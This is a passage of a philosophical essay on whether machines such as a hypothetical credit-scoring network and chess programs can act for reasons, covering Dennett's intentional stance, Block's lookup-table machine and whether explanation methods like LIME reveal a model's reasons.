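The main objection to the taking condition goes back to Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. If taking is simply believing that the premises support the conclusion, it seems that the thinker must also take her premises and this new belief together to support the conclusion. That requires another belief, and so on, so she never reaches the conclusion. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, discusses a similar regress about what justifies the taking, along with Boghossian's reply that taking is a kind of intuition. If it just strikes the thinker that one thing follows from another, she has not inferred that it does, so the regress stops. But it is doubtful that people have such an intuition every time they make an ordinary inference, such as concluding that the streets are wet.

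Other philosophers reply that drawing a conclusion from premises simply is representing them as supporting it, so the taking does not come before the inference. On another view, the mind has rules of inference built into its architecture, and a thinker whose thoughts follow such a rule thereby takes the premises to support the conclusion, at least implicitly. This last view is the most promising for machines, since every program has rules built in. But it is about transitions between thoughts, so it would apply to a machine only if the machine had thoughts.

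It may be simpler to give up the condition. Wright (2012) recommends this, comparing inference with rational action. A thirsty person who sees a glass of water and drinks it has acted for a reason, and it seems excessive to require the further thought that thirst and water together support drinking. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, doubts that the condition is the right test of a theory of inference. Without the condition, SmartCredit would not need to grasp that late payments support a low score, but it would still need to believe that Lucie paid late, because inference starts from things the thinker accepts.

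### From a thermostat to a dog

A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The bending both registers the cold and turns on the heating, so no part of the device could count as a belief that the room is cold, separate from a desire for it to be warm. The thermostat therefore lacks the pair of attitudes that Davidson's account requires. It does reliably match the heating to the temperature, which looks a little like one of Mantel's competences, but it has no belief or motivation for the competence to connect. Nor does it face a question about whether to switch on, or draw a conclusion. We can sensibly ask why the heating is on, but the answer is a cause rather than a reason for acting, so the thermostat doesn't meet Anscombe's criterion either.

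A young sunflower follows the sun because one side of its stem grows faster than the other. It differs from the thermostat because light is good for it, and one could even say there is a reason for it to turn. But on all of these accounts, acting for a reason takes more than having a good of one's own. The plant doesn't turn in order to get light, in Anscombe's sense, because it doesn't know what it is doing, and the other accounts all require a belief, an intention or a judgment that the plant lacks.

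SmartCredit processes far more information than either, but it isn't clearly closer to acting for a reason. Its weights combine the information in the file with how much each item counts towards the score, and no separate part of it represents the bank's goals. If the bank decided to favour first-time buyers, it would have to retrain the network or adjust its output. The fact that late payments lower the network's output isn't enough to show that it takes them to support a low score, because the same is true of the clerk's printed card. SmartCredit therefore needs some further feature to pass Boghossian's test, and greater complexity is not obviously such a feature.

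A conventional chess program comes closer. It keeps a representation of the board, works through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best prospects. The representation and the scoring are separate, so a programmer could reverse the scoring and the program would use the same picture of the board to try to lose. This is the structure that Davidson's account asks for, with one state that represents how things are, another that ranks outcomes, and a move that results from both. The program also abandons a sacrifice if its search shows that the sacrifice won't open the file. Anscombe has a similar test for people, since nobody can be doing one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the other won't happen. Hieronymi's question whether to make the move has a counterpart as well, in the choice that the search closes. What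 remains in dispute is whether these states are beliefs and desires, or only occupy the places that beliefs and desires would occupy in a person. (AlphaZero also searches ahead, but a trained network does its scoring, and it is harder to say what the states of that network represent.)

A dog that wants a walk may fetch its lead. If its owner has moved the lead, the dog looks for it elsewhere or scratches at the door, and after a long walk it leaves the lead alone. We would naturally say that the dog wants to go out and thinks that bringing the lead will get it out. If so, it satisfies Davidson's account, and probably Mantel's too, because bringing the lead usually works and the dog has learned that it does. Hieronymi says that agents may face only implicitly the question of whether to act, so the dog could satisfy her account as well. Anscombe's account is harder for the dog to satisfy because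 it cannot answer "Why?", and so is Boghossian's if taking one thing to support another requires the concept of support.

### Whether acting for a reason needs language

Anscombe does not exclude animals from acting for reasons. Near the end of *Intention*, she says that we naturally ask why a cat is slinking along and answer that it is stalking a bird, although the cat can't express any knowledge of what it is doing. Hans-Johann Glock's 2019 paper on animal agency opposes philosophers who set stricter requirements. *Practical Animal Reasoning* (Niederl 2021) sets out Glock's argument and tries to extend it.

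Glock understands behaviour as activity guided by perception and aimed at satisfying needs. Behaviour becomes action when the animal meets two further conditions. It must be able to respond differently to the same stimulus, as dogs do when they learn not to attack strangers. It must also have beliefs that are separate from its desires, so that it can use the same information for different goals. Leopard frogs supposedly meet neither condition. A frog snaps its tongue at any black spot in its field of view, even if the spot isn't a fly or the frog isn't hungry, so its response is tied to what it registers as closely as the thermostat's is. Pigs, by contrast, look for a mud puddle only when they want to wallow.

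Glock argues that an animal pursuing a goal of its own acts with an intention, and that the goal or intention with which it acts is a reason for which it acts. He also holds that reasons are facts, so the animal needs to be aware only of its surroundings, not of its own mental states. But animals can be mistaken. A dog may bring its lead because it expects a walk when its owner has put on a coat only to take out the rubbish. To cover such mistakes, Glock allows that an agent can act on a merely "potential" fact. Agreeing that reasons are facts doesn't settle who can act for them. Niederl cites Alvarez both for this view of reasons and among the traditional authors who would not extend acting for reasons to animals.

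Glock's opponents reply that acting in light of a reason requires being able to reflect on it. Reflecting on a reason requires thinking of it *as* a reason, which takes the concept of a reason, and they hold that only creatures with language have that concept. A dog may be aware that its owner is wearing a coat, but on their view it does not think of this fact as counting in favour of anything.

Glock accepts that reflection of this kind takes some mastery of language, but he denies that acting for reasons does, because nobody could learn to reflect on her reasons unless she already had some. This reply is effective against the view that the ability to reflect develops before the ability to act for reasons, but weaker against the view that a child acquires both together as she learns to answer "why?" with "because". This second view implies, however, that a toddler who drags a chair to the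 cupboard to reach the biscuits, but can't yet answer such questions, is not getting the chair for a reason, which is hard to believe.

Niederl thinks Glock concedes too much. He argues that some animals without language can have the concept of a reason by Glock's own standards for having a concept, and he cites research suggesting that animals attribute intentions to one another. This research is at best indirect evidence, because a chimpanzee might recognise that another wants a banana without thinking of anything as a reason for its own behaviour. But if Glock's reply works, animals can act for reasons even if Niederl is wrong.

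On Glock's view, a machine could act for a reason without having words or the concept of a reason. It would still need to respond flexibly and to have beliefs and desires that could vary independently of each other. After training, SmartCredit always gives the same file the same score. The chess program separates its representation of the board from its scoring, but it cannot choose to pursue anything except what the scoring rewards.

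### The accounts compared

| Account | What a system must have | How this must be connected to what it does | Does it need language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | Something it wants, and knowledge of what it is doing without observation | The action has a place in an order of means and ends | Not for intention, though animals can't express theirs |
| Davidson | A belief and a pro-attitude | They rationalise the action and cause it in the right way | Not on the face of the 1963 account, but Niederl lists Davidson among the opponents of animal reasons |
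| Mantel | A true belief and a motivation | Each step shows a competence | No |
| Hieronymi | A question that is open for it, and an intention | It treats a consideration as settling the question | The account does not say |
| Boghossian | Beliefs that serve as premises | It takes them to support the conclusion, and concludes because of this | Disputed |
| Glock | Beliefs and desires that can vary independently | It pursues its own goals flexibly | No |

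Davidson, Mantel, Hieronymi and Glock all support premise 2, because each makes acting for a reason depend on the agent's own beliefs, desires or intentions. Glock's requirement is the weakest of the four. Boghossian's condition leaves the premise open because it is about inference rather than action. If one extends it to action, it also supports the premise, as does Wright's proposal to drop the condition, because both start from things the thinker believes.

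Whether Anscombe would accept premise 2 depends on how one reads it. She thinks that whatever acts for a reason acts intentionally, which is close to what the premise claims. But the premise also says that an intentional agent acts *because of* its attitudes, and she denies that a motive is a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers since Davidson have explained intentional action by a mental state of intending, while recent followers of Anscombe resist this. If her followers are right, we can't show that a model lacks intentions merely by failing to find such a state inside it. We would have to consider what it does over time and whether its steps are ordered as means to ends, like those the man at the pump describes in his answers.

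On all of these accounts, a system must have some belief or desire to act for a reason. Someone who thinks the chess program has reasons for its moves would therefore do better to argue that its representation of the board is a belief than that the program doesn't need beliefs.

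## The intentional stance

People who agree on how a chess program works can still disagree about whether it believes or wants anything. Daniel Dennett thought much of this disagreement was idle. He proposed asking how well one can predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and he came to hold that a system one can predict well enough in this way really has them. If he is right, premise 3 of the no-reasons argument is false of some machines.

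### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three strategies for predicting a chess computer's moves. A player who adopts the *physical stance* starts from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, and works out how the energy from her keystrokes travels through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, and only this stance can predict how the machine will behave when it breaks down, for example when it is flooded. But the calculation has far too many variables for anyone to carry out. People mostly take the physical stance towards a computer when something simple is wrong, such as when it isn't plugged in.

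For the *design stance* she needs to know what the machine's parts are for. If she has the program, she can work out the designed response by following the instructions herself, without knowing anything about the transistors. She can also work with larger units, such as a part that generates strategies and a part that tests their consequences. Her prediction will fail if a part malfunctions. Predicting the machine this way also takes a lot of work, and Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to do it.

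The *intentional stance* requires much less. The player ascribes goals to the machine, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and gives each some weight. She also ascribes to it information about the position, then works out its most rational move under the rules. Dennett calls it a small step from there to calling the information the machine's beliefs and the goals its desires. She might predict that the machine won't take her knight because it knows that it would later lose its rook.

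This saves labour but adds risk. The player has to assume both that the machine works as its designers intended and that they designed it well, so she will predict the wrong move where the program is weak. She may also misjudge what information it has, or play too badly to find the best move herself. Even so, Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering. The stance usually rules out most moves, though it seldom picks out a single one.

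Dennett later defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". Zerilli quotes this definition in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* and uses the stance to defend some ways of explaining models. The word "usefully" matters because one can describe anything as a rational agent. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which supposedly believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. "Voluminously" adds that the stance has to yield many predictions, as it easily does for a person or for a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another.

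### Patterns in noisy dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to say what the intentional stance detects when it works. He begins with six printed frames, A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all six, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row to make five black squares, but random noise interfered with the printing. Dennett calls the underlying pattern "bar code".

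One way to transmit a frame exactly is to send a "bit map", which lists every dot in turn. This takes 900 bits and works for any frame. But frame D has only 1 per cent noise, so describing it as "ten black, ten white and so on" and then listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. By the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition, a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the bit map. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

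How much a description saves depends on the noise. Suppose that the noise level is the chance, *p*, that a dot comes out in the wrong colour. By a standard result in information theory, the most economical way of recording the exceptions then takes about 900 × H(*p*) bits on average, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). For Dennett's frames this gives the following figures:

| Frame | Noise level | Bits needed for the exceptions |
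|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 |
| B | 10% | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 |
| E | 33% | 823 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

The description must also include the squares, which takes a few more bits. This makes it slightly longer than the bit map for frame F. Nobody could tell that frame from pure noise, although the same program printed it. In frame A, a quarter of the dots are wrong, but the squares are still easy to see.

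Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown are betting on what the next dot will be. Jones bets on a plain bar code pattern and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a much more complicated description and expects to be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown may claim that his pattern is the real one and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones can reply that his own pattern takes hardly any effort to use, gives him more bets worth making, and makes him just as rich. Dennett counts both patterns as real because both do better than chance. Which one to use depends on how serious an error would be and how much calculation one can do.

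The intentional stance also gives up some reliability to reduce calculation, but it reduces it far more. Dennett imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. An observer could predict the machine perfectly by applying the rule to every cell, but she would have to calculate the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. If she realised that the machine was playing chess, she could work out White's best move in her head and use it to predict what the cells would do, with some risk of error.

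### Beliefs without a further fact

If Dennett is right, the fact that we can describe a trained model without mentioning beliefs or desires is very weak support for premise 3. We can also list 900 dots without mentioning the black squares they form.

Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs must be structures in the brain, something like sentences in a language of thought, and that we could predict people's behavior from their beliefs only because such structures were at work in them. Dennett replies that an orderly pattern doesn't need a similarly ordered mechanism behind it. A system's behavior can follow principles of good design that aren't written down anywhere inside it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. He quotes Anscombe, who thought that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning described an order present whenever people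 act with intentions, rather than actual mental processes.

How far this threatens premise 3 depends on which of Dennett's claims one accepts. In 1971 he said only that one can explain and predict an intentional system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The predictions are the same whether one calls these beliefs or "belief-analogues." A defender of premise 3 can accept this and still hold that the chess computer merely behaves *as if* it had beliefs. By 1981 Dennett had rejected that distinction, arguing that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behavior the strategy reliably predicts, and that to believe some particular thing is just for that belief to appear in the most predictive interpretation.

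On the later view, one has to test premise 3 model by model. Someone who treats SmartCredit as an assessor that believes what is in Lucie's file and wants to avoid bad debts will predict that late payments lower the score. But she could make the same prediction from the design stance, by remembering that the programmers trained the network to imitate human assessors. Neither method lets her predict how following fans of French film affects a score. SmartCredit also outputs only a number, so there is little variety in its behaviour to predict from the intentional stance. The case for saying it has beliefs looks weak, and the case for the clerk's printed card is even weaker, since reading the card is as quick as guessing what it "wants". The case for the chess program is much stronger, although Dennett himself called the rationality of such machines "pinched and artificial".

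There may also be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires a system has. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett has Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her mind agree in general but differ in detail, and they sometimes make opposite predictions, even about momentous decisions. Each is right some of the time, and neither can find anything in the results that would improve his account. Dennett holds that in such a case no deeper fact settles which of them describes Ella's real beliefs. Someone who examined her brain could predict her behavior better than either of them, but would no longer be taking the intentional stance.

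This affects reasons as well as beliefs. Suppose one commentator says that a chess program moved its bishop to open a file, and another says that it moved the bishop to protect the king. If their interpretations predict its play equally well in the long run, there is no fact about which of them gives the program's reason. Davidson would find this hard to accept. On his account, the loan officer refused her neighbour either for his debts or for the old insult, depending on which motive caused the refusal. Dennett could often separate her motives by looking at more of her decisions, such as whether she lends to strangers with the same debts. Where that fails, he would have to say that the question has no answer, while Davidson would say that it has an answer we don't know.

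### Thermostats and a giant table

A common complaint is that Dennett's test counts too many things as believers. A thermostat turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" the room is warm enough. The stance even works for lightning, which an electrician once described to Dennett as wanting to find the best way to ground. Dennett accepts these cases and doesn't try to draw a sharp line between real believers and things we merely treat as believers, because he thinks any such line would be arbitrary. He instead describes how a system can have more or less of what it takes to be a believer.

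Dennett says a thermostat has at most about half a dozen beliefs, and they are hardly about anything. An engineer could connect the same mechanism to other devices to control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about the mechanism makes its states concern heat. Suppose she gives it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that it can be told how cold it is, some geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition gives its states more functions and makes it harder to think of another job the device could do without being reorganised. When nobody can think of one, Dennett says the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

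He adds that such a system responds to changes in its surroundings. If someone moves it, its senses register the difference and it enters a new state that suits the new place. SmartCredit appears to meet only half this standard. Its weights would be useless for almost any job other than scoring credit. But if the bank began to record incomes in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the network would go on multiplying and adding as before and produce nonsense scores.

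Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. Two systems could match in all their actual and possible behaviour and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently. Block's counterexample to judging intelligence by behaviour alone is a machine that behaves impeccably but does nothing internally that deserves to be called thought.

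Block's machine holds a typed conversation of limited length. Its programmers have written and stored every conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on to the end. It could discuss anything, but it only looks up strings. A judge who took the intentional stance would predict it very well, so it seems to have beliefs by Dennett's test, but most people agree with Block that it has none.

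The table would be too large to build. Even if the judge had only a thousand remarks to choose from at each turn, her side of a twenty-turn conversation could go 10⁶⁰ ways, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block needs only the possibility of such a machine to show that good behaviour doesn't require intelligence, so the size of the table doesn't refute him. But it suggests that good behaviour is strong evidence about the inside of any machine that someone could actually build. Dennett makes a related point when he says that his apparently shallow test puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of a genuine believer. SmartCredit, for example, can't be a table of old cases, because its 150,000 weights are too few to store millions of files.

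*Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner processes. The machine gives only the answers that its programmers supplied, like a suitor reciting love poetry that someone else is whispering to him. But the judge sees only the words on the screen. To discover that the programmers had supplied the answers, she would have to learn something about how the machine works or where it came from, which is close to what Block wanted to establish.

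Dennett could accept the result, because he says in the abstract of *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) that any system the strategy predicts and explains is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". This view is hard to reconcile with Davidson's and Mantel's accounts of acting for a reason, which both depend on how the action comes about. Someone who finds those accounts plausible has to look inside a model before rejecting premise 3, however well the stance predicts the model's behavior.

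### Prediction, explanation and whose reasons they are

A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. One could likewise accept that the intentional stance predicts a chess computer's moves but deny that it explains them. Dennett answers that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found something in the world that affects what happens, and can test this by changing one thing at a time. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The colour of the lettering matters much less than what passers-by take the sign to mean, so their beliefs are part of the explanation.

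This distinguishes the stance from the barometer, since nobody can prevent a storm by pushing the needle up. A programmer could get the chess program to take the knight after all by changing its record of the board so that its rook appeared safe. But a critic will reply that this shows only that the record affects the move, not that it is a *belief*. Dennett thinks there is nothing further to show, so the dispute is again about whether his test of belief is right.

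The intentional stance may also stop predicting well in new situations. A commenter on *grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the stance as an account of the human concept of agency but denies that it can support predictions that an AI system would cause human extinction. The stance may have worked in every situation observed so far, but none of those involved extinction, so we would need another reason to expect it to work in that case. The commenter suggests looking for that reason in the details of how the system works, or in trends and in what its training favours. The same caution applies to less extreme cases, such as a chess program that reaches a kind of position its programmers never considered.

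Another worry is that if we choose to take the intentional stance, the reasons we find may be ours and not the machine's. Robert Nozick raised a version of this worry with Dennett. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, as an engineer predicts what a thermostat will do. They would not need the intentional stance, so it might seem that from their point of view we had no beliefs.

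Dennett replies that we are free to choose whether to take the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials, but if they don't see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, they have missed something real. Or suppose Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and says, "You're coming home early? Within the hour? And bringing the boss to dinner?", and then asks the caller to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians could match this prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and the human's success would look like magic to them.

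The reply is convincing about people, because the pattern in the stockbroker's conduct is still there when a Martian ignores it. It is less helpful in deciding which machines count as having beliefs. By the bit-map test alone, the clerk's card shows a real pattern too, since "it wants to avoid bad debts" summarises its totals more briefly, though more roughly, than a full list. The card was excluded earlier because nobody *needs* the intentional description of it, and how much anyone needs such a description does depend on how clever they are. Dennett can answer that the pattern in the card is very poor compared with the one in a person. But then having beliefs is a matter of degree, and there is no clear point at which premise 3 becomes false.

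### How people explain machines

People often take the intentional stance without arguing for it, and psychologists have studied when they do so by collecting people's explanations of behaviour. Bertram Malle's model of everyday explanation provides the most useful categories. People usually explain an intentional action by the agent's reasons, but sometimes they cite the *causal history* of those reasons instead. For example, "The loan officer refused him because debt had ruined her parents" explains why she gives debts so much weight, but it doesn't imply that she thought about her parents as she read the file. For unintentional behaviour, such as tripping on a kerb, people just give a cause.

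The bank's account of how SmartCredit learned from human assessors resembles a causal history of reasons. But that kind of explanation describes where reasons came from, so it works only if SmartCredit has reasons. If it has none, its training merely caused the score, as the kerb caused the fall.

In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019), Maartje de Graaf and Malle compared how people explain the behavior of robots and humans. They reported that people used the same kinds of explanation for both, including ones that mention mental states, but at somewhat different rates and in somewhat different ways.

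In a larger study, of driving, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025, *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*) first recruited 54 people in the United States to watch short animations of traffic seen from above. Each person saw seven of fourteen scenes and wrote about what a blue car did in them. In one scene, the car turned right and stopped for pedestrians at a crossing. The researchers told half of the participants that the car was self-driving and called it just a car for the rest. For each scene, they asked participants to describe the car's actions, explain why it took these actions over others "to reach its goal", explain how the scene influenced it, and suggest a change to the scene that would make it act differently.

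Another 382 people then rated 986 of the responses, excluding the plain descriptions. They judged how far each response concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, and how satisfying, complete and detailed it was. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a quality score. The more a response seemed to concern the car's goals, the better the raters thought it was, and this predicted both quality and trust better than any other feature they judged. Telling writers that the car drove itself made no detectable difference to the quality of their responses or to how much the responses seemed to concern goals. The researchers also found phrases that express purpose, such as "in order to" and "wait to", in 138 of the 361 plain descriptions, although nobody had asked for purposes there.

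Some details of the design weaken these results. The researchers told the writers where the blue car was going, which already suggests a goal, and their list of purposive phrases included "have to", which may not express a purpose. The questions for the raters called the car self-driving whichever version the writer had seen, so the study didn't test how people judge explanations of a human driver. Responses to the question about the car's goal scored slightly higher than those about changes to the scene, but responses to the question about what influenced the car scored higher by almost exactly the same amount. Someone who writes that the car "could have just kept going" has also answered the question about changes without really trying to explain anything.

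That last point matters for Lucie, who may want to know what change would have got her the loan. Gyevnar and colleagues describe earlier research in which a simple program judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, and people found counterfactual explanations of its verdicts *more* satisfying than causal ones. They suggest that people take the intentional stance when a system is complex enough to seem like an agent. They also think a refused applicant may reasonably expect to hear about the bank's monetary goals as well as the features that affected the score, but those are the bank's goals rather than the model's.

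The driving study is good evidence that people readily describe machines in terms of purposes and like explanations that do the same. It can't show that the machines have purposes, because people attribute purposes too easily. Adults under time pressure sometimes accept purposes even for inanimate processes, and drivers complain that a car "doesn't want to start" without believing that it has desires. Gyevnar and colleagues make this point themselves, and they warn that a company could draw attention away from its car's designers by describing an accident in terms of what the car wanted.

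Dennett's test of the intentional stance is whether it predicts behavior, not whether people adopt it or enjoy it. The raters judged how satisfying they found each explanation, and Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations by purpose help anyone predict what a self-driving car will do. An experiment could test this by telling one group what the car is trying to achieve and another how its controls work, then asking both what it will do next in a scene new to them.

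## Whether explanation methods reveal a model's reasons

Engineers already have tools that produce short accounts of why a model gave a certain output, and people often call these accounts the model's reasons. The field that builds such tools is called explainable AI (XAI). According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), XAI aims for everyday explanations rather than full scientific ones. Everyday explanations need no general laws, and at most they describe causal relations between the variables in one model. Lucie would probably be content with such an explanation, but philosophers disagree about whether it could ever give her SmartCredit's reasons. John Zerilli defends explanations in terms of a model's "beliefs" and "desires", and a group that includes Kevin Baum and Eva Schmidt defends explanations in terms of its motivating reasons. Joris Graff thinks both are mistaken.

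### Explaining one output with a simpler model

Much of XAI consists of post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Often the method builds a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Perhaps the best-known method of this kind is LIME ("Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation"). It is "local" because it explains one output at a time, and "model-agnostic" because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights.

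Suppose the bank applied LIME to Lucie's score. LIME would make many altered copies of her file, with a late payment missing from one and a higher income in another, and run them all through SmartCredit. It would then look for a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few items, that comes close to SmartCredit's scores for these copies. If *f* is the original model and *g* the simple one, LIME chooses the *g* that minimises

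Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

The sum runs over the altered copies *z*. The factor π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble Lucie's real file, so errors on those copies count more. Ω(*g*) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of *g*. The weights in *g* are the explanation. They might show that late payments lowered the score a lot and income lowered it a little. They hold only for files like Lucie's, so the neighbour who scored 800 might get quite different weights.

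LIME's developers, Ribeiro and colleagues, used it on a model that sorted photographs of wolves from those of huskies. LIME makes its altered copies of a photograph by hiding patches of it. The developers found that the model was telling the animals apart by whether the picture contained snow. The wolves in the training photographs generally had snow behind them and the huskies did not.

Zerilli calls this a very pure case of intentional explanation and writes it out as reasoning: the classifier believes that snow indicates a wolf, there is snow in this picture, so it concludes that the animal is a wolf. Anyone who knows that snow is not part of what makes an animal a wolf can see that this is a bad reason. Zerilli argues that the explanation is enough for us to dismiss the classification as unjustified, although it describes almost nothing of what happens in the network.

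### Explanations that are good enough to assess a decision

Some critics object that XAI explanations leave out most of how a network works, and sometimes don't match its workings at all. Zerilli replies that explanations of human decisions have the same defects. He claims that we can often judge whether an automated decision is justified from an explanation that is structured roughly like an explanation by beliefs and desires and also tracks what the system does.

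Zerilli begins by arguing that a machine that takes over a human official's job should, at first sight, be held to the same norms as the official. We accept that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him. We don't ask to examine her brain, which is no easier to follow than a deep network. He borrows the psychologist David Marr's idea that some systems consist of so many interacting processes that the interaction "is its own simplest description". Zerilli counts both people and deep networks among these systems, and sees little sense in holding one to a radically higher standard than the other.

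*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the claim that people and AI systems are equally opaque. When a parole officer says she refused a prisoner because of his violence, her colleagues can hold her to that reason, and she will often try to decide the next case accordingly. A LIME explanation of a network's output doesn't affect the network's later outputs in this way. This difference weakens the claim, though less so if the network's parameters are fixed, because the network will then compute the same function in every case without being held to an explanation. But that function may not depend on the factors the explanation mentions.

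Zerilli's next point, which doesn't depend on parity, is that explanations by beliefs and desires are short and support predictions. He imagines a council that bans tall buildings. It could publish images of each member's brain during the debate, but it would be far more useful to say that most members thought the ban necessary to protect the area's recreational facilities. Predictions let us check an explanation. If someone claims that certain factors produced a decision, we should be able to predict the same decision when those factors are present again. Prediction isn't sufficient, because we could predict an agent perfectly by simulating it and still not understand why it did anything. Zerilli asks only that the predictions be at least as accurate as those based on the explanations human decision-makers give.

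In the third step Zerilli applies this to trained models, chiefly neural networks trained by supervised learning. He thinks something in our interpretation of these models can play the same role as a belief, though he doesn't claim that they literally have beliefs. His example is a network that sorts prisoners by their risk of reoffending. It takes 80 inputs, such as the number of earlier arrests and the age at the first one, and has three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 neurons. He treats the inputs as beliefs that someone has fed into the network, and the generalisations it acquired in training as "built-in" beliefs.

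Zerilli makes up some crude generalisations to show how they would help. In one example, the network rates prisoners as high-risk if their offence is above category 8 and they are over 21, or if they have offended more than a certain number of times, and as low-risk if they have behaved well. We can then easily predict a low rating for a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with a category 7 offence. He also cites Dressel and Farid, who found that a simple formula using only a person's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as an American risk tool with 137 variables, which, as far as anyone knows, isn't a neural network. This is weaker support than he suggests, because two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree about particular people. He adds that if a network linked high risk to Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union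 picketing, that would be all a prisoner needed to know to challenge his rating in law.

The last step is to show that XAI already produces explanations of this kind. The wolf classifier is one example. Another is a method that explains why a network classified a tumour as malignant by showing similar tumours from its training data, much as a doctor might support a treatment plan by citing earlier cases.

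### A classifier's trivial desires

The "desires" in this picture are much less substantial than the beliefs. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature despite disturbances, and a chess program tries to win against an opponent trying to stop it. The parole network does nothing comparable. It reproduces the kind of response it learned in training, and saying that it *wants* to do so only redescribes that behavior.

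Zerilli replies that even a trivial goal helps us predict decisions. If we know that a parole officer associates certain facts with reoffending, we still can't predict her decisions unless we know that she is trying to judge the prisoners fairly. She might be corrupt and want to free a friend. A classifier has no ulterior motives, so we can always safely assume that it will act on its "beliefs". He concedes that its desires are somewhat trivial compared with its much richer beliefs.

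This concession weakens his position more than he suggests. We need to know the officer's goal because she could have had a different one with the same beliefs. A programmer can likewise reverse a chess program's scoring without changing its record of the board. In the parole network, the same weights carry both the "beliefs" about reoffending and the "goal" of rating prisoners, so we can't vary one separately from the other. Once we know how the network responds to each feature, attributing the goal of assigning a rating to it doesn't change our predictions.

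The beliefs are not essential to Zerilli's argument either. To find the fault in the wolf classifier, we need only know that snow raises its score for "wolf", which we could test by showing it a husky in the snow. Zerilli accepts that explanations that don't mention agents would serve just as well if they were equally brief and predictive. So his argument supports using short, idealised explanations to assess decisions, but gives little reason to think that these explanations reveal motivating reasons.

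One of Zerilli's own cases shows that an explanation can predict a model's behaviour very well and still give the wrong reason for it. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, but receives no information about race. A post hoc explanation might attribute a prisoner's high score to his race. Zerilli admits that this would be somewhat misleading, but he thinks the explanation would still be valuable if it predicted scores accurately, because it would have picked up a real correlation. That seems right if the aim is to find unfair patterns. But race can't have been a reason for which the model gave the score, since the model had no information about it.

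### When a short explanation is not enough

Zerilli thinks short explanations are sometimes inadequate. They clearly fail when they don't predict the system's behaviour, which can happen if many features contribute equally to an output. A list of two or three features would then mislead, and a full list would be too long to help. Engineers who want to repair or improve a system also need to know more about how it works. Zerilli suggests, more tentatively, that we should expect deeper explanations of simple systems, because their outputs resemble decisions less. Such systems are also easy to explain in full.

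In the hardest cases, we know which factor influenced the system's output but can't tell whether it should have. For example, a system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma recover more often than others. They do so because hospitals treat them more aggressively, not because asthma protects them. A doctor who knew only that the system associated asthma with recovery might send home a patient who needed intensive care. Further research explains this correlation, but some correlations stay unexplained, and then even a detailed account of the system won't show whether its recommendation was a good one. Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss such findings just because they are counterintuitive.

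Lucie could be in this position. If LIME reported that following fans of French film had lowered her score, and people who follow such fans did default more often, she would know what had counted, but the bank still wouldn't know why it was connected with default. *Artificial intelligence explainability* objects more generally that XAI methods describe which features carried weight but don't offer good reasons for a decision. Zerilli could agree with most of this. He uses "justifying explanation" to mean one that lets a person with the relevant knowledge judge the decision, and that judgment may well be unfavourable.

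### Reasons without awareness

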